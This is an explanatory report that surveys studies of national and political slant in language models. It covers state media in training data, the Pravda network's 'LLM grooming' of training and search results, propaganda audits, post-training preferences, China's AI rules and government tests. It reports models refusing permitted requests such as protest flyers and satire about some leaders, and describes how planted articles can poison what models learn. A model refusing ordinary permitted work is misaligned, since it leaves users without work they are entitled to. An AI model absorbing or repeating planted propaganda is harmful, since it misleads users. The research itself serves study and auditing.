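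The fifth study used questions written by real users instead of the researchers. It took 822 Chinese-language prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. In a separate sample of political prompts from the ChatGPT collection, half asked for a text such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% asked for information or an opinion. A slant in such answers can therefore reach other readers through the texts users write with them.

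### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so one government's media policy is more likely to have shaped much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models roughly 134 political questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable to its government than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers either differed little from the English ones or were more critical.

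This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text their languages have online. To rule out the possibility that these languages produce more favorable answers about every government, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The trend did not appear. The main result also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, and it held for three of the four models when Chinese did.

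Between November 2023 and February 2025, the team tested commercial models that developers have since largely retired. For the paper's release, the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English.

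According to the project's *Cross-National Audit*, the repeat of the sixth study excluded any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original had scored refusals like other answers. The exclusions removed 2.5% of the questions for GPT-5.5 but 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the DeepSeek results describe a much more selective set of questions.

Messing also reports that the newer models complete far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones did. Larger models generally memorise more, but part of the increase may come from changes in the test. The project's *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much. The scoring software then searched the whole reply for the missing words. The researchers rescored the older models' replies the same way but did not retest those models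 under the new conditions. Comparing state phrases with general web phrases within each model is more reliable, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the general web phrases.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone. Nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with an identical one that never saw state media, and developers may have introduced some of the differences between languages in post-training. Bladon and Bent attribute models' national preferences mainly to post-training. Together, the six studies make a strong case that state media is one cause of the slant, but they cannot show how much of it state media explains. A smaller gap between languages would not prove that the influence had gone, because a developer could close the gap by having the system translate every question into English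 first, which would leave the state's wording in the training data.

### The Pravda network

The influence these studies describe could be accidental. The team said in Good Authority that it had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to shape models' output, but that it expected them to try in future. Many observers believe the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, is already trying to do this.

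In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network, which then had more than 190 sites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The sites write little themselves and mostly repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). One site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, The Decoder reported. Because the network published so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested in February 2025 that its intended audience was software. The tactic became known as "LLM grooming".

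A planted article can influence a chatbot's answer in two ways. If it passes the developer's filters and enters the training data, it can change the model's weights. Its effect competes with that of all the other text on the subject, but can last until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A chatbot with web search can also find the article while answering a question and add its text to the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the effect can begin soon after publication, and the answer may link to the source.

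Reports about the Russian disinformation network often confuse training data with retrieved data, the pages that a chatbot finds by search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covered an investigation by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The title mentions training data, but the passage Meduza quoted from NewsGuard described an attempt to infiltrate chatbots' "retrieved data".

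As a precaution, the developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed the Pravda network's pages and other sites under EU sanctions from their Russian training text. Their decision does not show that Pravda articles had changed any model. Routine removal of duplicates may also limit the effect of reposting the same stories, although translated copies are harder to detect.

The search tool a model uses can affect how closely its answers follow a state's account. In August 2026, Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* compared models' answers in Persian to questions about Iran, scoring them from 1 (agrees with the Iranian state's account) to 3 (challenges it). The average scores of seven models using the same search index were within 0.08 points of one another, while those of five models using their own search tools were within 0.20. Both ranges are small. Changing a question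 from opposition vocabulary to state vocabulary had a much larger effect, moving scores by 0.67 to 1.08 points when models used their own search.

In the same test, search did not always run even when it was switched on. Gemini searched for only 21% of the Persian questions, compared with 54% of the same questions in English. It answered the rest from what it had learned in training, so a Persian speaker may depend more on the training data than an English speaker using the same product.

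### Why audits of Russian propaganda disagree

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit gave the Pravda network its reputation. The company tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories the network had spread. According to Riddle, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 34% of 450 answers, refused in 18% and debunked them in 48%. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda sites.

The first academic follow-up, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found far less disinformation than NewsGuard had. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counting some answers as disinformation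 even though they had flagged the claim.

The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used its narratives without mentioning their origin, and 52% rejected the claims outright.

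The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, including answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or roughly 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or roughly 34% of all its answers.

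The largest audit, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), tested five leading models with 6,000 questions that software generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Even when a question concerned a propaganda narrative, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with it, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions.

| Audit | Questions | Answers | Main result |
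|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 450 | 34% repeated the falsehood |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 prompts on broad and obscure false claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Stories from one sanctioned organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% to 34% presented it as true |
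| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with the narrative |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide to what someone asking about the war in general would see. GDI's result applies to the rarer case of a user asking about a specific claim that almost only pro-Russian sites have covered. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral Large answered eight times, and its replies ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Military analysts have more reason than most people to ask about a particular village, so the low average may understate their exposure.

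Alyukov and colleagues find little evidence of grooming and attribute most Pravda citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles can invent a story that no newspaper has covered and so supply the only pages a search will find. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially. Their evidence counts more strongly against the idea that the network has changed how chatbots answer questions about Russia in general.

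Overt state media may be a bigger problem than the Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. These sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids cannot explain them. The answers were generally factual but rarely disclosed that a source belonged to a state.

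ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of chatbot answers, given in five western European languages, about the war in Ukraine. It said it had too little access to data to tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale. None of these audits compares versions of a model trained with and without the Pravda network's articles, so they cannot show what models learned from those articles in training. The developers could run that comparison, since they have the models and the data.

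## Whether a model favours its developer's country

Post-training can give a model a national preference that its base version did not show. In the most direct test so far, by Bladon and Bent, post-training usually moved models towards their developer's side. However, the developer's nationality does not reliably predict how a model will answer. A Russian model preferred American accounts of history to Soviet and Chinese ones. Across 24 American and Chinese models, the developer's country had no detectable effect on which side the models were more willing to help.

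### How post-training can create a preference by accident

Where post-training relies on people's rankings of answers, an algorithm usually learns to score answers as those people would. Further training then pushes the model towards high scores, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the effect on the log-odds between two answers is simple:

new log-odds = old log-odds + (difference in score ÷ β)

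β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers differ only in that one sides with country X and the other with country Y, and raters choose the pro-X answer 60% of the time. The algorithm learns a score difference of ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41. If β is 0.2, a model that began neutral ends at about +2.0 (0.41 ÷ 0.2), or odds of 7.6 to 1 in favour of X. Real training does not fully reach this theoretical result, and real answers differ in many other ways. Even so, a mild preference that many raters share can become much stronger in the model.

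Raters can bias a model towards a country without intending to. Those who mostly read one country's news may judge answers that match it to be better informed. A written guideline to reward answers that rely on trustworthy sources helps the governments and newspapers that raters already trust. The people who write example answers may use the same two or three states whenever they need an aggressor, and the model can learn that association along with the format.

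Refusal rules can also affect countries unequally. A rule against helping users break the law could lead a model to refuse to write a satirical poem about the king of Thailand, where insulting the monarch is a crime, but to write one about the king of the United Kingdom. Developers can also aim for a political result, and Chinese regulations require some such results. The same pattern in a model's answers could come from a political aim or from a general rule like the one above.

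### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models, each from a different developer. Both versions of a model share the same pre-training, so any difference between them should come from what the developer did afterwards. They used the country-swap test described earlier, with 79 scenarios of 13 types, from border skirmishes to trade coercion. They filled the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries and asked the questions in English, French and Chinese. The main results come from the 31 scenarios that passed the opposite-question check.

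The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In English, its base model scored −0.15 for China, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat model scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The shift of 3.06 multiplies the odds by about 21. (An 18-fold shift is reported in the paper's abstract, but that figure matches the chat model's final odds.) Alibaba had pre-trained the model mainly on Chinese text, so the neutral base score is evidence against the theory that training on Chinese text is enough to make a model favour China.

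The table shows all seven models' scores in English. A positive score means the model favoured China. The last column gives the score when the chat model first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Shift from base to chat | Chat model, forced choice | Chat model, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | +3.06 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu, China | +1.36 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
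| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | +0.42 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | −0.25 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 | Meta, US | about −0.75 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Google, US | about −0.75 | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral, France | −2.04 | −2.77 | −3.27 |

All of the seven models except Yi moved towards their developer's side, meaning towards China for the Chinese developers and away from it for the Western ones. With only seven models, the statistical support is mixed. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. Only the t-test result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

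A model can move towards China without favouring it. Qwen was the only Chinese chat model that clearly favoured China. Baichuan and Yi were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, and GLM was just below neutral. After reasoning, three of the four Chinese models leaned against China.

The Western models did not consistently favour their own countries. Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 for France when asked in English. The Western models' preference against China was also weakest when the other country was the United States, the opposite of what would be expected if American models favoured their own country. Among the Chinese models, Qwen favoured China by more than 4 points against Japan, the United States and France, but by only 1.11 against Venezuela and 0.78 against Indonesia. Yi favoured China over the United States by 1.43, but favoured Canada over China by 1.80.

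Qwen's preference did not depend on how politically charged the topic was. It averaged +3.10 in scenarios on topics such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes, and +3.09 in those on more procedural topics, such as airspace and maritime incidents. A rule confined to a few sensitive subjects would probably have produced a gap between the two averages. However, the scenarios had to make sense for any pair of countries, so they left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where such rules are most likely to apply.

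### How far the result can be trusted

The results held up when Bladon and Bent changed the prompts. The chat models, unlike the base models, had received an extra sentence that acknowledged valid views on both sides and asked for one answer anyway. Removing it from the chat prompts and adding it to the base prompts for Qwen and Mistral changed the shifts by only about 0.3. Rewording the question did not reverse either model's preference.

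A more serious weakness is that the GLM base model behaved unlike the other six. It scored −1.47 for China, and its preferences varied far more from country to country. Post-training reduced that variation in GLM but increased it in every other model. Zhipu may have already trained the published "base" model on instructions, in which case the comparison does not show GLM before and after post-training. Leaving GLM out would reduce the count to five of six and raise the sign test's p-value to about 0.22.

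Mistral's shift, the second largest in the table, is a problem for a different reason. It is based on small probabilities, since in English the base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04% and the chat model gave them 9%. All seven models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters (weights), because Bladon and Bent chose models that would run on a single graphics card. The much larger commercial models may behave differently.

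The most serious doubt is whether the base models' neutral scores show that they had no preference. A base model has had little practice in answering questions, so it may have absorbed a view of China from its training text without using that view to choose between two letters. Post-training teaches the model to answer the question, and so might expose an existing preference instead of creating one. Six of the base models put at least 99% of their probability on the two letters, which shows that they recognised the format, but not that what they had learned about the countries affected the choice. Bladon and Bent think Qwen's large shift points towards a new preference, but they accept that they cannot rule out an existing one, so their title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, is more definite than their conclusion.

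### Models that prefer another country's account

Developers do not reliably pass on their national viewpoints to their models. Salnikov and colleagues tested four models, including GigaChat-Max from the Russian bank Sberbank, on historical events involving two countries. In the unlabelled version of the test, a model could choose either country's position, or answer that both were equally correct or both wrong. GigaChat-Max chose the American position in 64% of answers about Soviet–American events. On events involving the United States and China, it chose the American position 71% of the time and the Chinese one 14%.

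Qwen 2.5 also leaned slightly towards the American position, choosing it in 31% of answers about American–Chinese events and the Chinese position in 21%. It most often called the two equally correct. The difference amounts to only four answers, because the model was asked about 14 events three times each, and 13 of its 42 answers favoured the United States while 9 favoured China. Of the four models, only GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured its developer's country, choosing the American position 81% of the time.

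These percentages partly reflect the content of the statements. When the researchers labelled each position with its country, GigaChat's support for the American side fell from 71% to 14%, and it rated the two positions equally correct in 62% of answers. Its earlier preference was evidently for the content of the American statements rather than for the United States by name. The researchers drew the events mainly from Wikipedia and used language models to draft some of the positions, so the American ones may have been closer to the accounts most common in all four models' training data.

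An explicit instruction affected the models' answers far more than the developer's nationality did. When the researchers told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, each of the four chose the Chinese position on American–Chinese events in at least 93% of its answers.

Evidence from ratings of political leaders is more mixed. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on subjects such as the economy and human rights. They distinguish absolute bias, which compares the ratings within one model, from relative bias, which compares the ratings of different models. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, so it had a relative bias towards him, but it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi, so it had no absolute bias in Xi's favour.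 Among the places it rated, DeepSeek rated Taiwan and Japan highest.

The Western models favoured their developers' countries even less. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did, and both American models rated Donald Trump, then in office, below neutral. Grok gave Volodymyr Zelenskyy a high rating, although its owner, Elon Musk, was publicly criticising him at the time. Chang and colleagues ran the survey in March 2025, so it covers models that developers have since replaced.

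DeepSeek's output also suggests a possible cause. Before rating Xi, the model generated reasoning that included a need to avoid "commentary on domestic policies", and its final answer expressed firm support for his leadership. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a guardrail, a rule that the developer imposes on answers. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of why it gave an answer.

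The best evidence that origin matters comes from a much larger study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), in which 19 models described 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model was then given its own description in a new conversation and rated how favourable the writer was to the person described. This avoids asking the models directly for an opinion. Chinese models working in Chinese described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models working in English did, while the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

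Both the developer's country and the language changed in that contrast, so either could have contributed to it. When Buyl and colleagues averaged over languages, models from different regions still differed, in broadly the same way as the languages did. But American models also differed clearly from one another, as did Chinese models. The self-scoring adds some uncertainty, since two models could write equally warm descriptions and score them differently.

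Surveys of everyday moral values show little effect of a model's country of origin. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

### Whom models help and whom they will criticise

A national preference could also affect which requests a model refuses. *PowerBench* tests this with requests for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. In one example, contributors to a national research archive vote on its terms of access, and a new graduate wants to become the one officer who sets them instead. The researchers varied the nationalities of the user and the people who would lose power, and put the requests to 12 American and 12 Chinese models.

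The models shared a slight bias against the American side. When a user from China or one of its allies wanted to reduce the power of someone on the American side, the odds of refusal were 17% lower than when the sides were reversed. The result was similar when users wanted to take the power for themselves, though the statistical evidence was weaker. But the models favoured American users who wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, so a general bias for or against the United States would not explain both results.

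The researchers expected the preference to follow the developer's country, but it was in the same direction in American and Chinese models, and no test found a significant difference between the two groups (p ≥ 0.43). Origin could still have an effect. Refusal rates for the two sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and with an overall effect that small, a comparison of 12 models per country could easily miss a modest difference between the groups. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning. The China-aligned countries in the test are poorer and less democratic than the US-aligned ones, so the preference may reflect those traits rather than the alliances.

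Models differ more sharply in their willingness to criticise governments. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models in March 2026. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), found that they refused 14% of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about authorities in five places that permit such criticism (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) and 34% in five that punish it (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The permissive group is not all Western, so the gap does not simply show a readiness to criticise the West, although news summaries can make it sound that way.

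The gap in refusal rates did not follow the developer's nationality. DeepSeek-V3 refused 7% of requests about the permissive group and 35% about the restrictive one. The corresponding rates were 0% and 30% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 1% and 30% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 16% and 59% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated the groups almost equally, at 23% and 24%. The figures for individual models are somewhat uncertain because some model names in one table are probably in the wrong rows. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan, but according to the text it never refused.

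Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none of the five against Xi Jinping. It also refused four of the five against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, so local law in each leader's country or territory cannot fully explain the refusals. In one refusal to criticise Turkey's president, it wrote that its policy applied to "any political figure, regardless of country", but its other answers contradict this.

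Refusing to mock a leader does not imply approval. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. They were less likely to recommend protesting against the restrictive governments, but they often cited the danger to protesters. Judging by refusals alone, a researcher would conclude that the models protect authoritarian leaders, but recommendations of support alone would suggest that they favour democracies.

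The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. Fortune (2026) linked the Board's results to the finding that Chinese state media reaches training data, and raised the possibility that the information rules of authoritarian states are spreading into AI products. But state media in the training data should make a model's opinions friendlier to those states, and the opinions on support were less friendly. Rules about safety and legality could explain the refusals at least as well. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it declined to criticise the king, and all six developers in the test tell users to obey local laws. A developer that applied such a rule in every country could still end up shielding the governments that punish criticism.

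### Which findings really conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Bladon and Bent's six-in-seven finding concerns the direction in which post-training moved a model, while Salnikov and colleagues measured where models ended up. A Chinese model could start with a preference for American accounts, move towards China in post-training and still finish closer to the American view. DeepSeek's ratings of Xi fit this pattern, since they were high compared with other language models' ratings but not compared with DeepSeek's other ratings.

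The results for Qwen 2.5 are harder to reconcile. The chat model that Bladon and Bent tested favoured China by about 18 to 1, yet Salnikov and colleagues found a slight preference for American positions. That preference remained when they named the countries, at 24% against 14%. They used a version with 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Bladon and Bent's, allowed it to call both sides equally correct, and asked about real events. In an invented incident, the two sides may differ only in their countries' names, whereas in a real dispute the model can draw on what its training data contained about the event. Qwen's preference for China may appear mainly when it has little other information about the dispute. Testing both versions on both kinds of question would show whether that is right.

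*PowerBench* and Bladon and Bent's study also seem to disagree about developers, possibly because *PowerBench* records refusals to help individuals, while Bladon and Bent's study records judgements about which state was in the right. Bladon and Bent's average also depends heavily on Qwen and Mistral. One or two strongly partisan models among a dozen might not noticeably change a group average in *PowerBench*.

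Studies appear to conflict over the role of training text mostly because they held different things constant. Waight and colleagues varied only the training text in their experiment with Llama 2, which showed that the text can matter. Bladon and Bent kept each model's pre-training the same and looked at what changed afterwards, which showed that post-training can matter too. Neither study shows which matters more in a commercial model.

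In Bladon and Bent's figures, all seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. Five of the seven chat models were also more favourable in Chinese, and the average gap between languages in the chat models was not distinguishable from that in the base models (p = 0.66). Most of these differences are small, and the Mistral and GLM base models are unreliable for the reasons given above. Still, the pattern agrees with the evidence from state media. Pre-training text may explain part of the gap between languages, even if post-training explains most of Qwen's preference in English.

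### An experiment that would separate the causes

A clean test would vary both the training text and the post-training. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on state-coordinated news and another on the same amount of independent news about the same subjects. They would then post-train two versions of each copy, one with Chinese raters and guidelines and one with American ones, to produce four chat models that differ only in known ways.

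Suppose the model with independent news and American post-training scores 0 for China. If state news alone raises the score to 1, Chinese post-training alone raises it to 2, and both together raise it to 3, their effects add up. If both together raise it to 5, post-training is strengthening something the model learned from the text. That would mean part of the preference was already in the base model, though a forced-choice question might have missed it.

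The test would need a measure that works equally well before and after post-training. One option is to give the model the start of a news report about an incident and compare the probabilities it assigns to two continuations, such as "unprovoked attack" and "defensive response". This works on a base model because it doesn't require the model to have learned to answer questions. Running the test in both English and Chinese would show whether the two causes affect the languages differently.

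To find which step of post-training makes a model favour its developer's country, researchers would need versions saved after the training on example answers, after the training on ranked alternatives, and after the refusal training. Bladon and Bent suggest using openly documented models such as OLMo, whose developers publish intermediate versions. If the preference appeared only after refusal training, for example, it would be more plausible that it was an accidental side effect, but researchers would still need the developer's guidelines and instructions to raters to establish its intentions. University researchers could run the experiment on small models, but only the developers of the largest commercial models have the data and saved versions needed to repeat it on those.

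## What audits found in Chinese models

Developers rarely publish the guidelines behind post-training, but the Chinese government has published political requirements for AI services offered to the public in China. Tests of Chinese models have found many answers that follow the official line. They have also found that some models criticise Beijing, and that some change their answers with the language, the format or the country where they are supposedly running. Anyone can download many of these models and build on them, so their leanings can reach people who have never used a Chinese app.

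### What the rules require

China's main rules for generative AI date from July 2023. Article 4, as translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires services to adhere to "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national and personal virtues, and forbids them to incite people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The rules do not apply to services that are unavailable to the public in China, so a developer could train a separate model for foreign users, but releasing the same model everywhere is cheaper.

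A national standard, in force since November 2025, turns these principles into numerical requirements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and other developers helped draft the standard. It lists 31 risks, several of them political, such as "harming the national image" and undermining national unity. The list also includes discrimination by nationality, so a model could in principle fail for treating countries unequally.

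Under the standard, developers should sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes the political risks. They can then train the model on approved answers and to refuse some questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of one set of test questions, but no more than 5% of another set, which covers China's political system, image and history, among other subjects. A model that refused all questions about Chinese politics would therefore fail, which gives developers a reason to teach the official position as well as refusals.

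The remaining option is a filter outside the model, which blocks questions or answers that contain listed keywords or that a second model classifies as risky. On a chatbot website, this filter runs on the company's servers, so a downloaded copy of the model doesn't include it. The copy still has whatever the model learned from filtered data, approved answers and refusal training, because these shaped its weights. A filter alone would not satisfy the standard, which requires at least 90% of the model's unprocessed answers to be free of the listed risks.

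The standard is a recommendation, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on an earlier draft, describes compliance as necessary in practice. Developers submit their keyword lists and test questions when they apply to launch a service, and the authorities also run their own tests. Enforcement of the data rules may be weaker. Bit Wise notes that companies could use non-compliant training data and hide it, and CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry. Qwen 2.5's shift towards China in post-training, described earlier, is consistent with training on approved answers but does not prove that Alibaba intended the shift.

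### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested how often Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Its first report, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models.

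The rates behind that ratio are fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The questions were politically sensitive, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes, so the rates for everyday questions would probably be lower.

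CAISI used the same kind of measure for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Each test question comes with a list of party talking points, and an answer's score is the percentage of those points it agrees with. CAISI (2025) reports that Kimi's average score was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

A score of 26% could come from many answers that each repeated about a quarter of the talking points, or from about a quarter of the answers repeating all of them, so it is not the share of answers that were propaganda. CAISI calls the score a measure of censorship, but it probably misses much of what people usually mean by that word, because a model that simply refuses to answer repeats no talking points.

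CAISI warns that Kimi's 26% is not directly comparable with the 12% for DeepSeek V3.1, because it added questions and talking points between the two reports. Within the second test, where scores can be compared, Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. CAISI's evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, covers capability and cost but not political narratives (CAISI (2026)), so CAISI's published narrative scores still describe models from 2025.

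CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI, and its tasks include advancing American leadership in the field. When it released the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". These interests may have influenced what CAISI chose to measure, though they do not make its numbers wrong. It counted agreement with Chinese talking points but not with American ones, so its test does not measure whether American models repeat their own government's claims.

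*Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions Far More* (2026) describes another study, in which Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton asked four Chinese and five Western models 145 sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer or gave distorted answers much more often.

### Estonia's questions about its own security

*Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, part of the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's February 2026 yearbook, goes beyond the usual questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan by asking DeepSeek about Estonia and its security. DeepSeek's answers about older events, such as the restoration of independence in 1991, were fairly neutral, but they became more evasive as the questions approached the present.

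One question concerned Lu Shaye, who as China's ambassador to France said in 2023 that former Soviet republics had no effective status in international law. DeepSeek avoided discussing the remark in both Chinese and English, while Western models summarised it and the Baltic states' reactions. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, DeepSeek described the two countries' relationship as mutually beneficial and mentioned no criticism.

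When the service asked DeepSeek about Russia's attack on Ukraine, about 80% of the answer was China's official talking points, although the question had not mentioned China. On the killings in Bucha, DeepSeek acknowledged the civilian casualties and the international investigations, then added that China had consistently supported peace and dialogue. It did not answer when asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there.

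The Estonian evidence consists of selected examples. The service did not name the model version or give the number of questions, so readers cannot repeat the test or judge how typical the answers were. It also concluded from DeepSeek's use of "we" that the chatbot was copying official statements. A model trained on such statements could produce the same wording from its weights, as the experiments with Chinese state media suggest. The answers alone cannot establish the service's broader conclusion that Beijing aims to instil a distorted view of the world in the West.

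CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that some Chinese models also diverted questions about human rights, opposition or ethnic minorities in other countries, reciting China's official positions instead. Some answers never mentioned the country in the question. A test limited to questions about China would miss this.

### Downloaded models and the products built on them

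The broadest qualitative study is *Guided Intelligence* (February 2026), which Colville, Yang and colleagues wrote with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. They tested models from ten companies, including foreign companies that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of what they call information guidance. This includes refusals, slogans, and answers that seem ordinary but play down criticism of China and emphasise its achievements.

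Colville and colleagues tested two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that CAISI had tested: the downloadable version, without internet access, and the chatbot on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web. The downloadable version stayed closer to Beijing's positions, even though it lacked the company's filter. The chatbot gave balanced answers on subjects such as religious freedom, citing sources like Human Rights Watch. On Xinjiang and China's international reputation, it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and showed a refusal. The researchers think that web search explains the more balanced answers, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

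Colville and colleagues' description of the downloadable version seems to conflict with CAISI's low English score for Kimi. The choice of questions may explain this. They focused on subjects on which Beijing has firm positions, while CAISI averaged results across a whole dataset.

Colville and colleagues also tried to expose hidden instructions in a small Qwen3 model. They wrote the start of its reasoning, including the words "my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China", and let it continue. The model listed rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. The researchers treat this as evidence of Alibaba's training, but they had already told the model that such rules existed, so it may have invented a plausible list. Sarah Cook reports in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that the same model listed a rule to be "neutral and objective" about the United States. Even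 if the model invented both lists, it treated the two countries differently.

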